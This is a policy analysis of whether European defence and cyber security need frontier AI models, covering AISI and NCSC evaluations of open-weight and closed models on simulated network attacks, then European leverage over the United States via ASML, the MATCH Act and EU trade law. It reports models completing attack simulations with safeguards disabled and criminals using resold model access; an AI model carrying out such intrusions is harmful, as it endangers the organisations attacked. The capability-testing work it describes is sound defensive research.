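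## Whether defence and cyber security require the best models

A hospital loses little by using an AI model that is a few months old, but a country's defenders may face opponents with a newer one. Researchers have measured fairly well how much this matters for cyber security. For the armed forces, the evidence comes mainly from government purchases and the war in Ukraine.

### Why attackers can use AI more freely

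The political scientist Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that the balance between attackers and defenders in cyberspace depends on what it costs each side to build and run the organisation it needs. Woodward and Rogoyski prefer her argument to the common claim that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders must guard everything. Either side can use AI to search software for flaws. An attacker can exploit a flaw at once, but a defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine, including those in town halls and clinics that have no security staff.

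Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Well-funded defenders do benefit from AI. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, and Google gave warning in time for it to be fixed. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM study in which organisations that used security AI extensively saved more than $2 million per breach on average, though such organisations are probably better run in other ways too. Woodward and Rogoyski expect strong defenders to gain and poorer ones, including countries without access to frontier models,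 to fall further behind. But access alone would not be enough, because a health service with the best model would still be exposed if it had nobody to install the fixes.

A country does not have to find every flaw itself. When an American software company uses a frontier model to repair its product, its European customers get the repair too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, as reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026). Losing access to frontier models would therefore do the most harm where only Europeans maintain the software, as with a national tax system or the controls of a European-built train.

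### What the NCSC has seen

In March 2026 the NCSC reported how well public models could carry out a simulated attack on a company network. Eighteen months earlier they had made almost no progress. By early 2026 the best model completed more than half of the attack, nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor, and a full attempt cost about £65. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agency added as reassurance that no public model had finished the attack and that the models' activity was fairly easy to detect.

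The first of these soon needed qualifying. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a similar simulation that AISI built. Mythos Preview was never on public sale.

By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that one of these tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. Yet the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were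 still noisy, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that exploitation was not yet rising in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI to find old, neglected weaknesses faster. Both are limited by the fact that the NCSC learns only of incidents that somebody notices, so it could be missing attacks by a careful state with a better model. In December the agency sharpened its tone again in a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

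### How Kimi K3 compared with closed models

In July 2026, the British and American governments' testing bodies jointly evaluated how close Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 had come to the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on two tests.

The first test measured how far Kimi K3 could get towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. But it never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

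The second test, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished six and seven times.

The tests are limited evidence about real networks because the simulated company had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for triggering an alarm, and the designers had deliberately left a route through the network. The testers had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

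A tool that usually fails is also much more useful to an attacker than to a defender. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts work only while nobody is watching, however, since each failure gives an alert defender another chance to notice.

### How far behind open-weight models are now

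In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI made its own estimate of the gap by comparing each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and it thinks its setup slightly underrated the open-weight models.

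Epoch AI's measurement is at the upper end of that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised the result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, so it predates the publication of a stronger model's weights.

That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new and better-protected simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On the easiest network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close (*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin, 2026). These are too few attempts to show that Kimi is better. AISI says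 the gap has "broadly held".

| Source and test | Best open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July: short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July: simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 |
| Barry, by October: cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December: new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5, from the release dates |

A European defender who lost access to Mythos 5 under the American order in June could download a model that performed similarly on these tests less than five months later, and so could every criminal. However, the tests measure how well a model attacks, and a model that is good at breaking into networks may be less good at repairing them.

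The gap in general ability is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts each open-weight model's lag from when a closed model that matched it on a general index of ability first went on public sale. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A defence ministry that refused to run Chinese models would face a general lag of about six months instead of three, unless it could buy closed models.

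A lag of a few months can separate models that never succeed at a task from models that always do, as it did on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 couldn't do it either. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run. The NCSC expects open-weight models to catch up with today's best closed models in 2027, which gives defenders some time to prepare, though they may not use it.

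### What European armed forces buy from American companies

Armed forces usually get AI as part of a larger system. In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its operational headquarters. The system combines data from many sensors and helps staff identify and choose targets. Britain agreed a broader partnership with Palantir the same year. The German armed forces' IT company and NATO's communications agency both chose Google cloud services that run without an internet connection. About a dozen European countries have bought or ordered the F-35 fighter, which needs software updates from the United States.

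These products would fail in different ways. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it ran on servers under American control. Google can't remotely switch off an isolated system in Germany, but it could stop supplying repairs and updates. The system would then become less useful and less secure over months, leaving time to negotiate or replace it.

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, after a public quarrel between the two presidents, and resumed when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. This is the nearest precedent for military pressure, although it did not involve AI models. Because the pause put pressure on a partner in the middle of a war, it is better evidence than the June 2026 order of what the United States might do deliberately.

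Much of Europe's military dependence on the United States is older than AI. NATO relies heavily on American satellites, aerial refuelling, missile defence and command staff. A European frontier model could help Europe make better use of the satellite images it collects, but it would not give Europe more satellites. A government choosing between a model and more satellites would have to judge which shortage would stop its forces first.

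### European suppliers and the war in Ukraine

Europe's best-known military AI company is Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021. It makes software for combat aircraft and builds strike drones, which it has supplied to Ukraine. In 2025 its software flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in tests with the manufacturer, Saab. Mistral has an agreement with the French armed forces ministry to run its language models on French infrastructure. Mistral also works with Helsing on models for defence.

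Ukraine has no frontier AI developer, but since 2022 it has used cheap drones to inflict heavy losses on a much larger army. Some of the drones carry small vision programs that keep them on target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. These programs have to run on cheap, low-power chips that could not run a frontier model. Footage from the front provides training data, and soldiers work closely with manufacturers, which helps improvements reach the front quickly.

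Ukraine's experience is good evidence that useful military AI does not require a frontier model. But Ukraine has also relied on American intelligence, Palantir's software and the Starlink satellite network, so its experience is poor evidence that a country can manage without the United States. Because Russia had no frontier developer either, the war can't show how Ukraine's methods would fare against an army with much better AI.

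The following division is a rough judgement, but it shows why one answer will not do for every task.

| Task | What limits it most | Cost of using a model several months old |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a drone on target | Small vision models, cheap drones, combat footage | Very little |
| Recognising equipment in satellite images | Satellites and labelled images | Little |
| Combining reports for a headquarters | Connections between systems, access to secret data | Usually modest |
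| Routine cyber defence | Staff, maintenance and speed of repair | Usually modest |
| Finding unknown flaws before an opponent does | Model ability and computing power | Potentially large |
| Designing new weapons or materials | Model ability, laboratories and factories | Potentially large if AI does most of the research |

The first four rows cover most of what European forces lack, and European companies can supply much of it. A ministry would have the most reason to pay for frontier access for the last two rows, but those are also the ones for which a supplier's government would have the most reason to refuse it.

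### What nuclear weapons can protect

French and British nuclear forces might preserve some independence whatever happens in AI. Forethought thinks the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack would give a country more bargaining power when it demands that superintelligent systems leave it alone.

France and Britain each keep at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find the submarines, shoot down their missiles or block the order to fire. Better AI could help with all of these. But searching an ocean takes many sensors, and stopping missiles takes interceptors, so an attacker would first have to turn its lead in software into a lead in industry. Forethought expects superintelligence to cause an "industrial explosion", which could produce such a lead. The submarines should therefore survive a rival's lead of a few months in AI,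 but they are not certain to survive whatever happens in AI.

Nuclear weapons also protect against only a small part of what a government that controlled AI could do. A threat to use them is believable when a country's survival is at stake, but not in response to higher prices, a smaller allocation of computing power or the loss of access to a model. Britain already had nuclear weapons in 1956, when American financial pressure helped force it to withdraw from Suez.

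France's nuclear force is more independent than Britain's. France builds its own missiles, while Britain draws its Trident missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy, which services them in the United States. Britain can still fire them without American permission. Other European countries control neither force, and would depend on France or Britain to take a risk on their behalf.

### Whether a trailing model is an adequate floor

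For most organisations, the likely attacker is a criminal using a cheap open-weight model, which the defender can download too. The defender also knows its own systems, and one good fix can stop many later attacks. The NCSC's observations are consistent with this. European organisations also benefit from fixes made by software companies with access to frontier models, as long as they install them promptly.

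Slow adoption can matter more than the gap between models. If a defence ministry takes twelve months to approve any new model, even the best one will be twelve months old when soldiers first use it. If the ministry cut approval to six months and used a model that started five months behind the best, its soldiers would be eleven months behind the frontier. Faster approval would help such a ministry more than better access would, and no foreign government could take that gain away.

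All of this assumes that a gap of a few months stays manageable, which it might not if AI takes over most AI research. Negele and colleagues' figures imply that the effective computing behind frontier training grows about fifteenfold a year, so a five-month lag is roughly a threefold difference. If the lag stayed at five months, the difference would be more than ninefold if progress ran twice as fast, and about 280-fold if it ran five times as fast. Effective computing is only a stand-in for military power, but Zero Energy shows how suddenly more ability can turn failure into success.

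The lag might not stay at five months. If open-weight developers sped up as much as the leaders, they would reach each level sooner and the difference in ability need not grow. If only the leaders sped up, because they had more chips or kept their best models to themselves, the difference would grow. The gap estimates above would not include models kept private, because they compare only models that outsiders can use or test.

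Breaking encryption is an early example of a restricted AI ability. US officials recently warned that AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. On 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, according to Martin. The restriction may well be wise, but it means that a European government without a comparable model of its own would struggle to check for itself which of its systems were at risk.

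For ordinary cyber defence in December 2026, the case for relying on models behind the frontier is stronger than the case for needing the best ones. The attacks that agencies have described mostly succeed because systems are poorly maintained, and few European organisations come close to making full use of the models they already have. The case for needing the best models is strongest for defence against a capable state, but it rests more on simulations and forecasts than on observed attacks.

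AISI could test whether defenders need the best models. It could add human defenders to its simulated networks and give them an open-weight model while the attackers use the newest closed one, then repeat the exercise with both sides using the closed model. If the defenders did almost as well with the open-weight model, it would be adequate for defending that kind of network. Armed forces could run a similar comparison in exercises, with one headquarters using last year's model and the other this year's.

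Governments could use real incidents as a second check by tracking the share of successful attacks on well-maintained networks that used a previously unknown flaw. If that share stays close to zero as models improve, good practice is still making up for an older model. If it rises first in countries without frontier access and later elsewhere, the lag in access is causing the harm. Governments could track this only if victims reported how attackers got in, and many companies prefer not to disclose this.

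## Whether Europe can apply pressure, and do so together

If the United States refused Europe the frontier models it most needs for its defence, European governments could try to reverse that decision by withholding something Americans need. To succeed, they would have to hurt the United States before its retaliation made them give up, and prevent it from buying off some of them.

### When a threat is credible

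Suppose access to American models is worth €30 billion to Europe, and Europe threatens to stop selling something unless it gets that access. Stopping the sales would cost European firms €6 billion, and American retaliation would cost another €9 billion. If there were a 40 per cent chance that Washington would give in, carrying out the threat would bring an expected gain of €12 billion at a cost of €15 billion. Europe would do better to back down. American officials can make the same calculation, so they would ignore the threat.

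The threat becomes credible if the chance of success rises above 50 per cent, or if Europe can reduce the damage from retaliation. If spare chips and second suppliers cut that damage to €4 billion, the total cost would fall to €10 billion, less than the expected gain. Preparing for a cut-off therefore helps a government bargain as well as cope with one. Preparation also makes access less valuable, but in this example the value of access would have to fall by a sixth to cancel the benefit.

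Washington would also weigh the harm from Europe's action against what it would lose by giving in. Selling models to Europeans normally earns American companies money, so moderate pressure might be enough to secure ordinary commercial access. But if American officials thought a model was dangerous in foreign hands, lost sales would do little to change their minds.

### What Europe could withhold

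| Source of leverage | Who controls it | When withholding it would hurt Americans |
|---|---|---|
| New ASML machines | The Dutch government | After a year or more |
| Repairs to ASML machines already sold | The Dutch government | Probably within months |
| Access to the EU market | EU institutions | At once, for companies that sell there |
| Industrial data | Thousands of private firms | Slowly, as American models fell behind at factory work |
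| Capital | Pension funds and other investors | Only if other investors did not step in |
| Restraint in selling chip machines to China | The Dutch government, within the reach of US law | After some years, as Chinese chip production grew |

These timings are rough judgements, and American retaliation could come faster. Brookings expects that even a cautious attempt by middle powers to build their own capacity would provoke a reaction. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the rules on foreign use of American cloud services, put tariffs on semiconductor equipment, or bring military protection into the dispute. Brookings therefore advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their supply-chain positions to apply pressure at all. It hopes that making the mutual dependence more visible will encourage restraint on both sides.

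### Why chipmakers need ASML, and ASML needs America

Chipmakers build a chip in layers, using a lithography machine to project each layer's pattern onto a silicon wafer. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced of ASML's older machines use deep-ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres, while its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. A laser produces the EUV light by striking tiny drops of molten tin, and mirrors made by Zeiss direct it onto the wafer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, ASML's largest customer, needs EUV machines to make Nvidia's leading chips.

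*Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) gives several reasons why Europe cannot use ASML's monopoly freely. Less than 1 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, so the company depends on customers in Asia and the United States. It develops and builds the EUV light source in San Diego, in a division that grew out of the American firm Cymer. The US government can also use the foreign direct product rule to control goods made abroad with American technology or software. And the Dutch government, not the EU, decides on ASML's export licences, so the US government can deal with the Dutch alone.

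The Dutch have restricted ASML's exports several times under American pressure. US defence officials raised the matter with their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019. The Dutch government then let ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China lapse in mid-2019, before the company had shipped any there, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. Fortune (2021) reported that the US was still pressing the Dutch two years later. In 2023 the Dutch extended the restrictions to some deep-ultraviolet machines, although China then provided about a third of ASML's revenue. An analyst at the bank Citi told Fortune (2023) that the new restrictions would not meaningfully change the company's long-term growth. ASML's sales have since reached record levels.

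In the summer of 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML answered that it knew the location of all 340 it had ever made, according to The Economist.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would turn this pressure into law. Senators from both parties introduced it in April 2026. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their export controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. If they did not, Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule to any machine with even one American component or piece of software, which covers nearly everything ASML builds. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese chipmakers.

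The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, responded to the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales, by telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). He lobbied in Washington in June and set out again on 9 December. Members of parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). None of these steps included a threat to withhold ASML's machines.

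Lobbying may still work. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considers the bill too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But it could come to a vote in December. Gallego expects Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology in any case.

Less money is at stake than one might expect from the political dispute. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the bill threatens €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's Chinese sales (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026). That is consistent with ASML's expectation that China will provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year. Morningstar thinks ASML could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere. The Dutch government mainly objects to Congress deciding what a Dutch company may export.

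Casteels concludes that the United States can "turn the screw" on ASML and the Netherlands cannot. The Dutch do have fewer alternatives, but he slightly overstates American control. If Washington could already block every ASML sale to China, Congress would not need a bill, and American officials would not have spent eight years persuading the Dutch. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, see this need for Dutch consent as a form of leverage. The United States could stop supplying light sources, but that would halt production of the machines its own AI industry relies on.

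### Why a halt in sales would hurt slowly

ASML has taken 26 of its 340 EUV machines out of use, which leaves 314. It sold 48 in 2025. If it stopped selling them for a year, the world would have 314 machines instead of the 362 it would have at that pace, or 13 per cent fewer. Existing machines would keep making chips, and the shortfall would take many months to reach data centres, because a factory needs months to install a machine and more months to finish the chips. Share prices would fall much sooner, and American investors might press for a settlement before any factory ran short.

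ASML would lose money immediately. Its sales were €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly €4 billion a month. Most of its machines go to Taiwan, South Korea and other places outside the United States, so a general halt would hurt governments whose support Europe wanted. A ban limited to factories in the United States would spare those governments, but TSMC could still supply Nvidia from Taiwan.

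Refusing repairs would probably work faster. ASML monitors its EUV machines online, and its engineers handle the parts in customers' factories. Without them, machines would break down one by one and stay broken. The servicing ban in the MATCH Act suggests that American legislators take this form of pressure on China seriously. But chipmakers spend hundreds of millions of euros on a machine expecting ASML to maintain it. If ASML stopped even once for political reasons, its customers would have a strong reason to fund a rival, however long it took to develop one.

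ASML protects Europe better against a long cut-off than a short one. The ban on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days, and halting sales of ASML's machines could not have affected American chip supplies in that time. If the United States rationed AI for years, a shortage of new machines would begin to reduce those supplies.

### The single market and the Anti-Coercion Instrument

Restricting American companies' access to the EU's 450 million consumers would immediately cost those companies revenue. But Europeans would lose the restricted services or pay more for them, and few European companies could quickly replace an American cloud supplier.

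Washington has already prepared to retaliate. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to develop tariffs and "other responsive actions" against foreign rules on American companies, according to Brookings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later hinted that the EU would have to relax its digital rules before the United States lowered its 50 per cent tariffs on steel and aluminium, according to Steptoe, an American law firm. A dispute about AI could therefore lead to job losses at steelworks, even those that hardly use AI. Burwell and Propp (2026) warn in *Digital sovereignty* that conflict over European technology rules could endanger a trading relationship worth $1.5 trillion. This prospect has made the European Commission cautious. According to WITA, an American trade association, the Commission took pains not to upset its new trade deal with Trump while preparing its technology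 sovereignty package.

The EU created the Anti-Coercion Instrument, nicknamed the "trade bazooka", for such disputes. The law, which has applied since December 2023, defines economic coercion as using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a decision. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. The law is also meant to discourage coercion and open talks to end it, according to Innovation Origins, a Dutch technology news site.

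No single country can veto the use of the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument. The Commission investigates first, normally for up to four months. Then at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, must agree that coercion is taking place. Germany, Italy and Poland have about 40 per cent of the population, so together with any fourth country they could block that decision. The vote should take about two months. If talks with the other government then fail, the Commission proposes countermeasures, and member states vote on those in a committee.

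Half a year is far too long to wait for a response to a sudden cut-off. The instrument would also have been a poor fit for the June order, because the US government demanded nothing from any European state. The MATCH Act fits the definition much better, because it would give two governments a deadline to change their policies and threaten their companies if they refused. The Dutch member of parliament Laurens Dassen proposed using the instrument over ASML as early as October 2023.

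### Industrial data and capital

Each European manufacturer owns its own production data, so a government that wanted to withhold the data would have to forbid manufacturers to share it. The ban would affect only future data, because nobody can take back what a model has already learned, and American developers could look for similar data in Japan or the United States. Federated training, in which the raw data never leaves the factory, would preserve more leverage, because the developer would need the manufacturer's cooperation each time it wanted to improve the model.

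Capital is also hard to use as a threat. Pension funds and other private investors hold most of it, and they owe their savers a return. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. These companies have many sources of money besides Europe. Europe would do better to offer capital, as in Forethought's proposal to buy stakes in AI companies, than to threaten to withhold it.

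Raising a large sum for this jointly would be slow. EU members must unanimously approve the long-term budget and any new EU revenue to repay common debt, and national parliaments must ratify the revenue changes. The EU also starts repaying its pandemic recovery fund debt in 2028. A few governments could invest through national funds instead, but they would have less to offer.

### A turn towards China

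Forethought argues that middle powers can credibly threaten the United States only if they have an alternative to it, and that China is the only other source of frontier AI. Umair Ghori of Bond University in Australia applies similar reasoning to ASML. He thinks the balance of leverage would shift "overnight" if the Netherlands relaxed its export controls, or merely hinted that they were conditional, because the controls are among the few effective tools the United States has for holding back Chinese AI.

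Hinting that Europe might sell China better chip machines could quickly alarm Washington, but the threat has to be believable, and Europe has good reasons not to carry it out. The EU calls China a "systemic rival", and Reiners reports that France and Germany proposed a trade tool in October 2026 that could close entire markets to Chinese goods. Selling the machines would strengthen a competitor that European manufacturers already struggle to match. The EUV machines would also need light sources from San Diego, so Washington could try to block the sale. The hint might also get the MATCH Act passed without winning any American concession.

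European companies can turn to China on a smaller scale by running Chinese open-weight models. Reiners thinks these models may be irresistible because they are much cheaper to run than American ones and perform about as well. Their use puts some commercial pressure on American developers without any government making threats. It gives Europe much less leverage over American models that China cannot match.

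The diplomatic alternative is also undeveloped. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. By 23 October the EU had received no formal invitation to join, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

### Why each ally is tempted by a separate deal

Suppose two European states can hold out together for a good agreement with Washington, or either can make its own deal first. The table shows what one of them would gain.

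| Its own choice | If the other holds out | If the other makes a separate deal |
|---|---|---|
| Holds out | 6 | 1 |
| Makes a separate deal | 8 | 3 |

Each state gets 2 more by making a separate deal, whatever the other does. But if both make separate deals, they get 3 each instead of the 6 each they would get by staying together. Washington could strengthen the temptation by offering 10 instead of 8 to the first state to leave, and it would recover the extra 2 through its better bargain with the state left behind.

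The two could prevent this by agreeing on a penalty greater than 2 for leaving. They might also stay together because they expect to negotiate again. A state that left would gain 2 once but lose 3 in every later round, because its partner would stop trusting it. Staying is then worthwhile if, after each round, the chance of another is more than 40 per cent. If Washington offered 10, the chance would have to exceed 57 per cent. But if the members of a coalition formed to bargain over superintelligence believed that a single agreement would settle their future, they would expect few later rounds and have little reason to stay loyal.

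EU law already makes members act together on tariffs, because the EU negotiates them for all its members and none can sign its own agreement. It does not do so for ASML's export licences. The Dutch would also bear most of the cost of using those licences to apply pressure. ASML's sales, recently running at €47 billion a year, equal about 4 per cent of Dutch GDP but only a quarter of a per cent of the EU's. Other members would therefore need to promise compensation before asking the Netherlands to put those sales at risk.

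Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* recommends majority voting, optional participation and penalties for free-riding, because a coalition in which everyone has a veto "moves at the speed of its least ambitious member". It describes Trump's preference for bilateral talks as "divide and conquer".

### What the EU got for joining Pax Silica

The EU's signature alone gave it little leverage when it joined the American-led alliance Pax Silica in June 2026, because member states were joining separately. Finland and Sweden were already members. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the Netherlands, Germany and Greece announced at the alliance's June summit that they would take part. The United States would therefore have had the cooperation of the Netherlands, where ASML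 is based, and of German industry even if the EU had not joined. France objected for a time, and described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

France dropped its objection after American officials gave informal assurances that members would not have to copy US chip export controls, for instance on ASML's equipment. The officials gave no assurances about access to chips or models. The assurance the EU received looks fragile because it does not bind Congress, and the MATCH Act would force the Netherlands to align its export controls with those of the US.

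The two sides also disagree about what members have promised. The European Commission says the declaration is political and not legally binding. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that calls signing the declaration a commitment and says signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings notes that the letter appeared to be aimed at China's new organisation, but that its wording could cover an independent project by American allies. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

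In November the United States asked its partners to go further, and nine countries, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed its San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. EU countries had complained that the definitions were vague and that signing could limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The Financial Times still expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within days, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The declaration sets up working groups but no common list of controlled goods. Europe's most likely coalition partners had again signed before the EU settled its own objections.

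### Canada, Japan, South Korea and Britain

Reiners reports that the EU and Canada are planning a broad partnership, partly to strengthen their bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI. Canada has energy and researchers, but it controls no chokepoint comparable to ASML. It also sends most of its exports to the United States, so American retaliation would hurt it badly. The partners also differ over China. Early in 2026 Canada agreed with Beijing to lower tariffs on Chinese electric cars, while France and Germany want stronger defences against Chinese goods.

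South Korea would add more immediate leverage. Its companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into AI chips. A factory can go on using the lithography machine it bought last year, but every new chip needs new memory, so a halt in deliveries would hurt as soon as stocks ran out. But a halt would deprive South Korean companies of their best customers, and the country relies on American troops for its defence against North Korea.

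Japan is starting from a similar position to Europe. Its government has backed Noetra, a project with 44 corporate and other investors that is developing AI for robots and factories. Brookings points out that Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could obstruct a project meant to give Japan more independence.

Washington has so far dealt with these countries one at a time. GMF's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* lists separate "tech prosperity deals" with Japan, South Korea and Britain. It also argues the United States knows it needs allies, and quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios calling complete technological self-containment "unrealistic for any country". This need makes cooperation likely, but it gives allies collective leverage only if they negotiate together.

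### The dispute over middle-power coalitions

Elbridge Colby, the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, wrote in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for an alliance. His argument and several replies appear in the German Marshall Fund's collection *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. Some evidence supports him. Canada and the EU differ over Chinese cars, and Japan and South Korea depend on American protection. Les Rencontres Économiques adds the example of BRICS, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its members dislike the American-led order but have no power to make binding decisions.

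Özgür Ünlühisarcıklı, one of the contributors to the GMF collection, agrees that there is no "middle-powers movement", but replies that countries can still form small coalitions for a specific purpose because their interests often overlap even when they share no ideology. Martin Quencez accepts that Europe will still need American technology and defence, but thinks voters who distrust the United States will not be satisfied to hear that there is no alternative. A third contributor, Carrie Lee, attributes the search for other partners to American bullying of allies. These replies help explain why governments want to cooperate, but do less to show that a coalition would survive American pressure.

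Small groups have the best chance when all their members face the same demand. The MATCH Act would put the Netherlands and Japan in this position, because it gives both the same deadline and threatens Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as well as ASML. The two governments could promise each other not to align their controls separately, and could ask the EU to prepare the Anti-Coercion Instrument. They would have 150 days, slightly less than the instrument's normal timetable, so the Commission would have to begin its investigation before the 150 days started. Each government would still be tempted to settle first to spare its own companies.

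## What a national government can do

Each EU member state controls many of the decisions that matter for AI, shares others with the EU, and has handed a few to it entirely. The Dutch government, for example, can refuse ASML an export licence, but it cannot negotiate its own tariffs with Washington.

### Which decisions are national

| Decision | Who decides in an EU country | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
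| National security | The national government | EU law still applies to many related decisions |
| Energy sources | The national government | EU rules for the energy market |
| Building permits | National and local authorities | EU environmental law |
| Income and company taxes | The national parliament | EU tax laws, which need every member's consent |
| Public purchasing | Each public body | EU tender rules for larger contracts |
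| Universities | The national government | Almost none, as the EU can only fund and coordinate |
| Export licences | The national government | A common EU list of controlled goods |
| Admission of non-EU workers | The national government | Some common EU rules for skilled workers |
| Subsidies to companies | The national government pays | The European Commission must approve most large ones |
| Rules for AI models | The EU | National authorities enforce only parts of the AI Act |
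| Tariffs and trade agreements | The EU | Member states vote on the EU's position |

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". A government can therefore decide for itself which AI models its intelligence services use, and the AI Act exempts systems that serve only defence or national security. However, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a government cannot avoid EU law simply by calling something a security matter.

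Article 194 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) protects each country's right to choose its own energy sources. A government can build nuclear plants to power data centres even if its neighbours object. It can also veto EU energy measures that are mainly about tax. But if it wants to offer a data centre cheap electricity, as some compute-for-access proposals suggest, it will usually need the Commission to approve the subsidy first.

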